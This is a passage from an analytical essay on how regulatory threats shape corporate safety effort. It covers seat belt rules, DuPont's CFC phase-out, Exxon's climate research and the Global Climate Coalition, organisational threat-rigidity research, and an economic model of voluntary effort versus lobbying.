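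By March 1987 at least 23 more states and the District of Columbia had belt laws, which together with New York's covered about 70% of the population, according to the Justice Department's *State of New York, et al., Petitioners v. Elizabeth Dole*. That was more than two thirds, but many of the laws might not have met the conditions. Under most of them, police could fine a driver for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for something else. New York and a group of insurers had asked a court to strike down the clause, which they called a "trap door", but the D.C. Circuit said in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Dole* (1986) that it was too early to decide. The clause was never triggered, and the full requirement took effect in September 1989.

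The car makers' lobbying for state seat belt laws was political resistance, since it aimed to remove a rule, but it very probably saved lives. Belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987. The Transportation Research Board found that it rose by more than 30 percentage points on average in states that passed laws, though it often fell slightly within a year. The lobbying helped the public because the government had made state belt laws the way to escape the rule. If the companies had instead needed Congress to limit NHTSA's powers, they could have spent the same money on that and left drivers no safer.

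The 1984 rule also contained a smaller incentive that rewarded engineering. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with an airbag, or with anything except an automatic belt, counted as one and a half cars towards the company's quota. By the 1987 model year, at least eight models had driver airbags. The number was modest, but designing airbags into a car takes longer than passing a belt law, and the companies still had reason to hope they would never need airbags.

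## Oil companies and makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 2002

DuPont and Exxon both employed scientists who understood that one of the company's main products could damage the atmosphere. Both companies paid for research in the 1970s, cut it in the early 1980s and spent years opposing binding limits. But DuPont endorsed an international treaty in 1986 and decided in 1988 to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas Exxon spent the late 1980s telling the public how uncertain climate science was.

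### A promise to stop

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

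In 1972, before anyone was threatening to regulate its gases, DuPont began asking where they went. It invited other manufacturers to a workshop that year, and 19 companies then formed a panel that eventually gave at least $20 million to university and government research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The industry became hostile once Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFC spray cans. Manufacturers bought full-page advertisements questioning the findings, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB.

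In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes this promise, and also quotes DuPont's chairman calling the ozone-depletion theory "a load of rubbish" in a trade magazine two weeks later. The promise committed DuPont to little, because the company would decide for itself when the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years, and warned that industries using CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

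*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the best account of what followed. (James Maxwell is not the economist who modelled forestalling.) DuPont's customers acted before the government did. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other big brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 federal agencies banned non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans, but most European governments did not. DuPont and its domestic rivals lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American ban. It also left them with too much factory capacity, so they could not raise prices for more than a decade.

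### Research stops as the threat recedes

DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes for CFCs in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the restrictions on CFCs beyond spray cans and eventually banning them. DuPont then helped to organise producers and users into a lobby called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The serious threat of regulation in the late 1970s therefore led to both a substantial search for a safer product and a new organisation to fight the rules.

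The National Academy of Sciences predicted in about 1979 that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone, but it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in reports of 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), the manufacturers' research panel told a United Nations committee in October 1981 that measurements indicated slight increases in ozone. DuPont stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

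This is good evidence that voluntary effort can depend on a threat, since the effort ended when the threat faded. But the scientific estimates fell at about the same time, so a company that sincerely wanted to protect the ozone layer might also have spent less after the Academy's new reports. Heckert's explanation, however, was that customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs, and that only a government could stop them from buying CFCs.

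### From a limit to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were causing it. The legal threat was also returning. The EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFC emissions endangered the public, and the Clean Air Act required it to act on that finding. When it did not, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production by 1986, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts.

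By June 1986, demand for CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost spray can business, and production was growing by several per cent a year. That month, Joe Steed, environmental manager of the DuPont division that made CFCs, and Mac McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, reviewed the science. They concluded that continued growth would deplete ozone significantly in almost every scenario they tested. The company judged that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively.

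That September DuPont publicly supported a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. The company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and it estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if customers and regulators provided the incentives. That November the American government sought a freeze followed by cuts of as much as 95%, according to documents at the Reagan Library (2024). The EPA wanted to finish within ten years, while DuPont lobbied against such strict terms and wanted 20 to 30 years. DuPont eventually backed the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required a 50% cut by 2000, partly because it preferred the treaty to a faster American phase-out.

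In a letter of 4 March 1988 that *Du Pont* cites, Heckert still denied that dramatic cuts were necessary. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an expert group, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately recommended cutting production, and in less than a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

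### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during that week in March. Science is a reasonable explanation for the timing of the 1988 announcement, because the panel's findings were new and alarming. It is a poor explanation for DuPont's 1986 statement, when the main new fact was that sales were growing again. That statement cited twenty years of measurements with no persistent change in global ozone and described the remaining uncertainties as large.

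Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs, and the substitutes were so hard to make that only a few big chemical companies could compete. The chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so customers would complain less about the higher price than its size would suggest. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont was thought to be ahead in a market worth $2.7 billion a year. Economists have modelled companies that lobby for rules because the rules hurt their rivals more, and European manufacturers suspected DuPont of doing this.

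However, DuPont's lead was modest, because it had let the research lapse and revived it only in 1986. DuPont had the same chance to sell expensive substitutes under a ban in 1980, yet it organised against the ban. Profit made regulation tolerable to DuPont, but something else must explain why it stopped fighting when it did.

DuPont probably supported a treaty because it feared a strict rule that applied only to American companies. It had already lost business to such a rule on spray cans. A domestic phase-out would have let European companies go on selling cheap CFCs abroad, while a treaty would bind them as well. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage from it. Almost at the last moment, these officials demanded that the treaty take effect only if all the producing countries approved it, and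 said this was to protect American industry from unfair competition, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

DuPont's managers treated their staff scientists far better than Philip Morris had treated Victor DeNoble. Senior managers accepted the recommendations Steed and McFarland made in 1986 and 1988. But DuPont had hired McFarland in the early 1980s, around the time it was dropping its work on substitutes, so employing a good atmospheric scientist was evidently not enough. Managers followed his advice after the threat of regulation returned, and when it also suited the business. The case supports the hopeful expectation that a threat strengthens internal safety advocates, although it can't show whether DuPont would have listened if their advice had been expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe also relied on help from DuPont officials, who had reason to remember the company as responsive.

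The treaty did lead companies to replace CFCs. DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. Electronics manufacturers, which used a CFC to clean circuit boards, switched to water or redesigned the process so that boards needed no cleaning. One environmental manager explained that "the writing was on the wall." These changes came sooner than DuPont had planned and cost it some of its most profitable sales.

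Environmental groups then sought to ban many of DuPont's substitutes. Many of the substitutes were HCFCs, which damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. DuPont argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in research on them. The argument was self-interested but had some merit, since the threat of regulating a dangerous product gives companies less reason to develop a safer one if that may be regulated too. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted the need to regulate the worst of them.

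### Exxon's climate research

Exxon's scientists were warning executives about potentially catastrophic warming by 1977. In 1978 they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise temperatures by 2 to 3°C, and one wrote of a "time window of five to ten years" before hard decisions about energy might become critical, according to the PBS series Frontline.

In 1979 Exxon equipped a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, to measure how fast the oceans were absorbing carbon dioxide. It budgeted more than $1 million for this over three years, from a research division that spent about $300 million a year. It also hired scientists and mathematicians to build climate models. The title of Inside Climate News' *Exxon Believed Deep Dive Into Climate Research Would Protect Its Business* indicates that the motive was at least partly commercial. Exxon has since told Frontline that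 the tanker study had nothing to do with carbon dioxide emissions, but a researcher who worked on it disagreed.

According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*, a memo of 18 June 1982 cut Exxon's carbon dioxide research budget for that year from $900,000 to $385,000, and for 1983 to $150,000. The tanker project also ended in 1982. The budget was no more than $250,000 a year in 1985 and 1986, and Exxon's scientists published no peer-reviewed climate research from 1986 to 1990.

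In January 1981, an internal Exxon planning document advised against a bigger research programme and said, "There is no near term threat of legislation to control CO2." That timing does not fit the story people sometimes tell, in which the company got rid of its scientists because it saw regulation coming. The document also mentioned a shortage of skilled people and said government funding was unlikely, and Exxon was short of money at the time. Econlib, a free-market economics site, takes the document at face value, as a judgement that more research would not have been worth the cost.

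Brian Flannery, who became Exxon's leading climate researcher, gave a slightly different account to the Los Angeles Times, saying that the company worried in the 1980s about "simplistic and drastic" proposals for regulation. But he connected this worry with climate negotiations, which date from the late 1980s, and a 1981 document is better evidence of what managers thought that year than a memory more than thirty years old.

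Exxon cut its research before there was a threat of regulation, and partly because there was none. DuPont did the same with its work on substitutes in those years. The threat to Exxon came in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen gave dramatic testimony to Congress and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Exxon then tried much harder to persuade the public that the science was uncertain. Its record is evidence that a threat of regulation leads to political resistance, but not that it leads a company to cut its research.

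Exxon's climate research was good. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every projection of global temperature they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Of the 16 projections, 12 came from models that the company's own scientists had built or run, usually with academics. The other four came from outside researchers, and Exxon's scientists had reproduced them in reports.

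The three researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some documents gave several projections for different levels of emissions. If each set is counted once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. After adjusting for how much greenhouse gas people actually emitted, the share was 75% on either count. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent scientists were predicting.

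They also calculated a "skill score", which is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one that does no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72% to 75%. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66% on the simpler version of the measure.

Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check their arithmetic. A more important limit is that projections with wide error bars pass the accuracy test more easily, though the skill scores suggest this had little effect. Nevertheless, in 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make "reasonable predictions".

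### The Global Climate Coalition

The treaty that DuPont had supported made companies that emitted greenhouse gases very concerned that they would be regulated next, according to The Intercept (2022). In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition, with 16 members, to prevent mandatory cuts in carbon emissions.

*Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the history of the Global Climate Coalition from tax filings, testimony, press reports and interviews. The coalition had 79 members at its peak in June 1991. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15% of the membership on average, although people remember the coalition as an oil lobby. Electric utilities made up about 22%, and coal, steel and railway companies another 22%. All the major oil companies were also represented by their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute.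 It is unknown who actually controlled the coalition.

Belonging to the coalition was cheap. In 1994 members paid between $2,500 and $10,000 each, on top of what they spent on their own lobbying. Dues of $10,000 cannot have taken much money away from safety work at a company like Exxon, which had been spending $900,000 a year on carbon dioxide research before the cut. The coalition's recorded spending totaled $8.3 million and peaked at just over $2 million in 1997, though there are no accounts from before 1994. A separate group that the coalition formed with several trade associations ran a $13 million advertising campaign in 1997 against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

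The coalition argued for voluntary measures, and in 1993 the Clinton administration adopted a climate plan that relied on them entirely. But in April 1995 governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding limits. That December the IPCC concluded that there was "a discernible human influence on global climate". That month the coalition's own scientists also gave it an internal primer on the subject. According to Brulle, the primer presented human-caused climate change as established fact and showed that nearly all of contrarian climate scientists' arguments were false.

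The coalition still told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts. It also joined a campaign against Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC chapter on human influence, whom critics accused of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. There is no sign that anyone punished the scientists who wrote the primer, even though they had told their employers' lobby the truth in the middle of a political fight.

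The attack on Santer failed, and in July 1996 governments endorsed the IPCC's report. BP left the coalition that October, when regulation looked more likely because the Clinton administration had just begun to support mandatory limits. Over the next few years most of the other big oil companies and the car makers left too. Shareholders were proposing resolutions against membership, and a photograph in Grist shows protesters in devil costumes at Shell's annual meeting in May 1997.

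The companies that left the coalition later may have stopped resisting only because they had won. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December, and the United States signed it in November 1998, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. The coalition tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, but an official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there". The same official or a colleague explained that after Kyoto many American companies decided the Senate would never ratify the treaty and turned their attention elsewhere.

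It is hard to judge how much the coalition contributed to the victory, since the senators voted unanimously and probably had their own reasons. In talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the coalition, officials credited its members with helping to persuade President Bush to reject Kyoto, but they may have overstated the coalition's influence to please their guests.

The oil companies also had less to gain from regulation than DuPont, which could expect to sell replacements for CFCs at a higher price and with few competitors. An oil company had no comparable product to sell in place of oil, so it had little commercial reason to stop fighting regulation even when its own researchers' forecasts were accurate. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits were spread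 thinly.

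## Why safety advocates may lose influence when their company is under attack

Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory while it was worried about lawsuits. DuPont acted on its atmospheric scientists' advice when rules on CFCs looked likely. Research on how organisations behave under pressure gives reasons to expect both reactions and some idea of when each is likely.

### Threat rigidity

In 1981 the management researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations become more rigid when threatened. Amabile and Conti (1999) applied this theory to a company that was cutting staff, and defined a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A bill that might ban a company's main product clearly fits this definition, but one that requires an annual report probably doesn't, unless managers think it will lead to something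 worse.

Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, describes how managers under threat pay attention to fewer things and use fewer sources of information, and how control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes make the organisation more likely to do what it has practised most. In a company facing a bill, a few executives might start meeting every morning, stop reading reports on other subjects, and take over decisions about product testing that a division head used to make. If the company has defeated bills before, they will probably try to defeat this one. Safety staff can lose influence this way even if nobody wants to punish them.

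If members of a group under attack blame an outsider and think they can win, they rally round their leaders, press each other to agree and ignore unusual proposals. If they blame themselves or expect to lose, the theory predicts that leadership will weaken and members will disagree more openly.

The theory usually predicts that a company will unite against legislators and campaigners, because they are obvious outsiders to blame and companies often defeat bills. But safety advocates should have more influence once the company looks likely to lose. DuPont's change of course in 1986 fits this prediction.

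The evidence for the theory is thinner than its popularity suggests. Staw and his colleagues relied on existing studies, whose definitions of "threat" and "control" varied, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. They admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. They also didn't think rigidity was always a mistake, because a practised response may be the right one when conditions have changed only a little. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the four decades of research that followed and found that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It also found that the field still needed to clarify which kinds of threat make organisations rigid.

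Some later results contradict part of it. In 2005 Clark Gilbert concluded that managers who see a disruptive change as a threat do find money to respond, but cling harder to their old routines for using it. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors repeated the study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies and only partly agreed, according to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Managers who expected a loss freed up money only when they felt they had a medium degree of control. Expecting a gain could also lead managers to free up money, if they felt in control.

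These studies were about changing markets, and companies may respond differently to laws. If the results carry over, a threatened company might increase its safety budget while its executives keep making decisions the same way. A bigger budget would then be poor evidence that safety advocates had gained influence.

Companies may also be able to prevent some of the rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick and Turoff, 2009) recommends methods such as crew resource management, airline training that teaches captains to listen to junior colleagues in an emergency. Before any political fight begins, a company could similarly guarantee its safety staff regular meetings with the chief executive.

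### Lawyers, lobbyists and the company line

A political fight can also silence insiders through legal caution about documents, which opponents in a lawsuit can demand, as smokers' lawyers did. Confidential requests for legal advice are usually exempt, though the facts behind them are not. Lawyers therefore have good reason to tell employees to write less, avoid speculation and send sensitive work through the legal department.

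This is sensible advice for winning a lawsuit, but it makes a safety advocate's job much harder. An engineer who wants to convince an executive three levels up usually needs a written report, because a spoken warning may not get past the person who hears it. A lawyer who edits the report first is most likely to cut the most alarming sentences, as Wigand found at Brown & Williamson.

A pending bill creates this problem less directly than a lawsuit does, because the bill alone doesn't give anyone the right to demand a company's files. But legislative committees can often subpoena documents, employees can leak them, and a public argument about whether a product is dangerous may encourage people to sue.

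The company needs to take one position in public, so an engineer who says it could comply within a year undermines lobbyists who call the rule unworkable. Managers may come to see disagreement as help for the other side. They have some reason to, since the former tobacco company scientists Victor DeNoble and Jeffrey Wigand both ended up helping the Food and Drug Administration.

When a company is fighting a bill, the government-affairs staff, who manage its lobbying, become more important. In a quiet year they may seldom see the chief executive, but during the fight the chief executive may call them every day because they know which legislators are wavering and which amendments might pass. The safety staff can keep all their old meetings and still lose influence, because the government-affairs staff now speak to the chief executive more often and about something more urgent.

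The support for these mechanisms comes mostly from examples of individual companies, especially cigarette makers, and from reasoning about incentives. It shows that these mechanisms can operate, but not how common they are.

### Getting senior managers to listen

Jane Dutton, one of the three researchers who proposed the idea of threat rigidity, later worked with Susan Ashford on "issue selling", their term for how employees get senior managers to take up a problem. Their 1993 article *Selling Issues to Top Management* starts from the fact that senior managers can attend to only a few issues at once, so whether they take up an issue depends partly on how an employee presents it. Raising an issue can also damage the employee's credibility.

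*The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) describes how American workplace safety staff had for years adapted their arguments to what executives cared about. Once companies began linking executives' pay to the share price, safety engineers argued that accidents bring bad publicity. One chemical company executive had said that "1,000 'Attaboys!' are wiped away by one 'Oh, shit!'"

People inside a company can get money to meet a safety rule even while their industry is fighting it, as in a textile case that Dobbin and Sutton retell. In 1978 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, lowered the permitted level of cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease. The industry fought the rule until the Supreme Court upheld it. Meanwhile, managers at one company automated production to reduce the dust, and won over their executives by documenting gains in productivity. It probably helped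 that the investment also paid for itself in other ways.

An advocate who can't argue that safety improves productivity has to argue that acting early costs less than complying with the rule later. That argument is weaker if executives think they can stop the rule. Suppose complying with a law would eventually cost $50 million, and acting early would cost $30 million. If the law is certain to pass, acting early saves $20 million. If executives think their lobbyists have an 80% chance of defeating it, the expected cost of waiting is only $10 million plus the cost of lobbying, so the advocate seems to be asking them to waste money.

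A safety advocate may do better by asking for something smaller. *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival* (Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an organisation's survival is at risk, employees who produce incremental ideas are more likely to keep their jobs during layoffs. An engineer who finds a slightly cheaper safety test fits that description better than one who wants the company to drop its opposition to a bill.

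### How vague laws created compliance staff

The best evidence that outside pressure strengthens internal advocates comes from American employment law. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress banned discrimination at work, gave employees a right to a safe workplace and regulated pensions, but left employers to decide much of how they would comply. Edelman (1990) studied personnel practices in 52 organisations in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* and found that the civil rights laws made it harder for employers to justify treating staff arbitrarily. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) summarises her 1992 article, in which she argued that employers are likely to create new offices and posts in response to a law that is ambiguous, constrains their procedures and is weakly enforced.

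Ambiguity helped these specialists much as it later helped the privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed.

Dobbin and Sutton tested the idea on 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia, who recalled which departments they had created between 1955 and 1985. Between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30%. None had an equal employment office or officer until 1968, but 40% did by 1985. Labour relations offices, which no comparable new law covered, did not generally become more common, so it is less likely that employers were just adding departments of every kind as they modernised.

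A mid-1970s study cited by Dobbin and Sutton found that safety staff generally agreed the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had raised their status and credibility. Companies now saw them as "necessary defenders against costly and embarrassing mistakes".

Dobbin and Sutton's own statistics fit this story less well. The rate at which employers created safety offices did not rise significantly in the 1970s. It rose only after 1980, when the Reagan administration was cutting enforcement. Dobbin and Sutton argue that managers had by then learned to defend these offices as good for productivity, which may explain the later rise but not the lack of a clear rise earlier. In the 1970s, companies may have enlarged existing offices, as many chemical and aerospace companies did, and a count of new offices would miss that.

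The study also found that before 1970, employers with their own legal office were much more likely to create a safety office. Management writers advised companies that a safety office would show a "good faith effort" if someone sued. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead one company to hire safety experts, even though it leads lawyers at another to silence them. Which happens probably depends on what the experts' files would show in court. Records of a company trying to prevent accidents help its defence, whereas a memo concluding that its main product is addictive hurts it.

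Creating an office doesn't give it much power. Edelman's 1992 study found that corporate affirmative action offices had fewer than two employees on average. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies and concluded that they tended to put managers' interests ahead of employees' legal rights. But some pressure did change results. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) found that government reviews of employers' practices had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits on the share of women and Black people in management, apparently because the reviews changed how organisations worked day to day.

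Specialists could also gain influence by exaggerating the threat. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) examined a new legal theory that let some employees sue over being fired without good cause. It compared published cases in six states with articles in personnel and law journals, and found that the journals greatly exaggerated the danger to employers. Lobbyists have the same incentive, because they become more important if executives believe a bill would ruin the company.

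Once companies had hired these people, they tended to keep them. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, describe how programmes that began under active enforcement in the 1970s survived the cuts of the 1980s under a new name. DuPont's research on substitutes for CFCs did not survive when the threat of regulation faded. A permanent department may be harder to close than a research project, and the employment laws remained in force even when officials enforced them less.

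The main problem with applying this evidence to regulatory threats is that the employment laws had already passed, so employers needed someone who understood them. A company facing a bill can wait to see whether it passes before hiring such a person. The research is good evidence that binding but vague rules can strengthen internal advocates, and much weaker evidence that proposed rules do.

### Telling the two effects apart

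The most useful evidence would be a record of who won disagreements between safety staff and other departments, from before the bill appeared until after it passed or failed. If the fight weakened the safety staff, they should start losing arguments they used to win, such as whether to delay a product, and perhaps regain influence if the bill fails. If the threat strengthened them, they should win more often while the bill looks likely to pass, and may lose influence if it fails. It would also help to know whether their warnings still reach the chief executive in writing, and whether a lawyer or lobbyist must now approve them first.

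Another test would be to compare companies with different chances of defeating the bill. Threat rigidity predicts that safety advocates will lose the most influence where executives blame outsiders and expect to win. The research on compliance offices suggests that advocates will gain the most where executives expect to have to obey a rule they don't fully understand.

Safety experts may resign because nobody listens to them any more, but a threat of regulation also makes their skills more valuable to other employers. A resignation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an expert had lost influence.

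The biggest difficulty in testing whether a fight weakens safety staff is that companies that choose to fight may never have listened to them. Safety staff would then have less influence at companies that fought a bill than at companies that accepted it, even if the fight had changed nothing. Companies can differ widely before a law passes. In Dobbin and Sutton's sample, chemical companies were more likely than most other employers to create safety offices even before the 1970 Act. Following the same company over time solves part of this problem, but the order of events can still mislead. Safety staff may first lose an argument about a product, and the company may then fight the bill because it has decided to sell the product unchanged.

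## Economic models of when companies improve and when they fight, 1992 to 2018

Whether a threat of regulation gives a safety advocate a good argument depends on whether executives think they can defeat the rule. Economists have made this more precise with models in which a company compares the cost of improving voluntarily with the cost of a political fight and picks the cheaper option. The models mostly leave out lawyers, careers and sincere beliefs, so they are little help in predicting who wins arguments inside a company. But they do show that a stronger threat need not produce more voluntary effort, even if every company is rational and knows exactly what it faces.

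In an early model from 1992, as Maxwell and colleagues recount, Glazer and McMillan showed that a monopolist that fears price controls may charge less than the most profitable price. Maxwell and colleagues' own model added the people who want the rule, who have to decide whether campaigning for it is worth the trouble.

### The three-stage model

Maxwell and colleagues published their model in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000, two years after the working version. It is about pollution, but they thought the basic story applied more widely, and safety standards were one of their examples. The companies and the public act in turn:

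1. The companies choose how much voluntary effort to make, which may be none.
2. Members of the public see what the companies have done and decide whether to pay the organising cost, which is a fixed amount. If they pay it, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the two amounts determine how much more effort the law will require.
3. The companies produce and sell their goods, and bear the cost of all the effort, voluntary and compulsory.

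The companies have no organising cost, because there are few of them and each knows fairly well what a rule would cost it. Lobbying has diminishing returns for both sides, so each member of the public and each company spends until the last dollar brings that person or company exactly a dollar's benefit.

Economists solve such a model backwards. They first work out the companies' profits for any level of effort, then how hard each side would lobby given those profits, and finally how much the companies would do voluntarily, knowing what would follow.

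When companies improve voluntarily, the public becomes less willing to fight for further improvements and the companies become more willing to resist them. Removing the first tonne of a poison from a river is worth more to the people downstream than removing the tenth, so if the companies have already removed nine, people will spend less on a campaign to get the tenth removed. Maxwell and colleagues call this making the public "soft". The companies become "tough" because each further improvement costs them more than the last.

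In the model, companies gain from voluntary effort only if it prevents the fight. Each unit of voluntary effort reduces what the law will add, but by less than one unit, provided that one side's lobbying has little influence on how well the other side's lobbying works. If a fight still follows, the companies end up doing more in total, and spending more on lobbying, than they would have in a fight without voluntary effort.

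Voluntary effort by companies can prevent a fight over regulation because it makes the public better off without one. It also improves what the public would get from a fight, but by less. With enough voluntary effort, the public would gain too little from a campaign to justify the cost of organising and lobbying.

Companies in this model therefore either improve voluntarily and avoid a fight, or fight and make no voluntary improvements. Economists would call improving and fighting substitutes, meaning that more of one brings less of the other. This is a serious weakness in the model, because real companies commonly do both.

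### When effort rises and when it stops

Proposition 1 is about companies that act together, for example through a trade association. If organising is very expensive, the public won't campaign even against companies that do nothing, so the companies do nothing. Below that cost, the companies do just enough to leave the public indifferent between campaigning and not campaigning. The lower the cost of organising, the more the companies have to do. This is the hopeful expectation in mathematical form, and Maxwell and colleagues also tested it on toxic emissions data.

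But if organising becomes so cheap that keeping the public out of the lobbying contest costs companies more than fighting, voluntary effort drops from its highest level to zero. This doesn't always happen. Maxwell and colleagues draw one case with the drop and another in which effort keeps rising as the cost of organising falls to zero. Which one occurs depends on how much the contest would cost, and so on how costs and benefits change as companies improve further. If further improvements stay valuable to the public but quickly become more expensive for companies, both sides would spend heavily in a fight, and the companies may prefer to avoid it even if the public can organise for free.

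Proposition 2 covers companies that decide separately. Each would like to avoid a law while its rivals do the voluntary work, so they can't keep up as much effort as they could together. They can still forestall a law if little effort is needed, because each company knows that the public will campaign if it fails to do its share. But as the public's organising cost falls and the threat grows, they give up sooner than companies acting together would, and a moderately strong threat may be enough to make them stop.

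Having more companies could make this problem better or worse. It increases free-riding, but it also affects how strict a law the public could win, and therefore how much voluntary effort it takes to keep the public from pushing for one.

### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are made up and do not come from Maxwell and colleagues. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses straight lines for costs and benefits, while the full model uses curves.

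Let v be the companies' voluntary effort and f the public's organising cost. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the public and costs the companies 1. If there is a fight, it ends in total effort of 4 + 0.5v, and lobbying costs the public 1 − v/8. The public gets v if it stays at home. If it fights, it gets

4 + 0.5v − (1 − v/8) − f = 3 + 0.625v − f.

The two are equal when v = 8 − (8/3)f, which is the least the companies can do to keep the public out. If they instead do nothing voluntarily and fight, complying with the law costs them 4 and lobbying costs them 1, so they will do at most 5 units voluntarily.

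| Organising cost (f) | Effort needed to keep the public out | Voluntary effort | Total effort, including any law | Public's gain after its own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.125 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Voluntary effort rises from 0 to 5 as the organising cost falls from 3 to 1.125, but drops to 0 if the cost falls any further.

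Total effort falls much less, from 5 to 4, because the public wins a law. The public still loses a lot, since it now pays for a campaign to get less than it used to get for free. Even if organising costs nothing, the public ends up with 3, which is less than it gets when organising costs 1.5.

The drop would disappear if fighting cost the companies more. If lobbying cost them 4 instead of 1, a fight would cost them 8, and they would voluntarily do all 8 units rather than face a public that could organise for free.

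Some American states pay for offices that represent customers when electricity companies ask for higher prices. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that such subsidies can help if organising is so expensive for customers that companies do nothing. But if the subsidies make organising too cheap, companies may give up voluntary effort and leave the public worse off.

They also prove, in Proposition 4, that whenever companies forestall a law, the public is better off than if it had fought companies that had done nothing, again provided that each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. In the example, with an organising cost of 2.25, the public gets 2 without a fight, but would have got only 0.75 by fighting companies that had done nothing.

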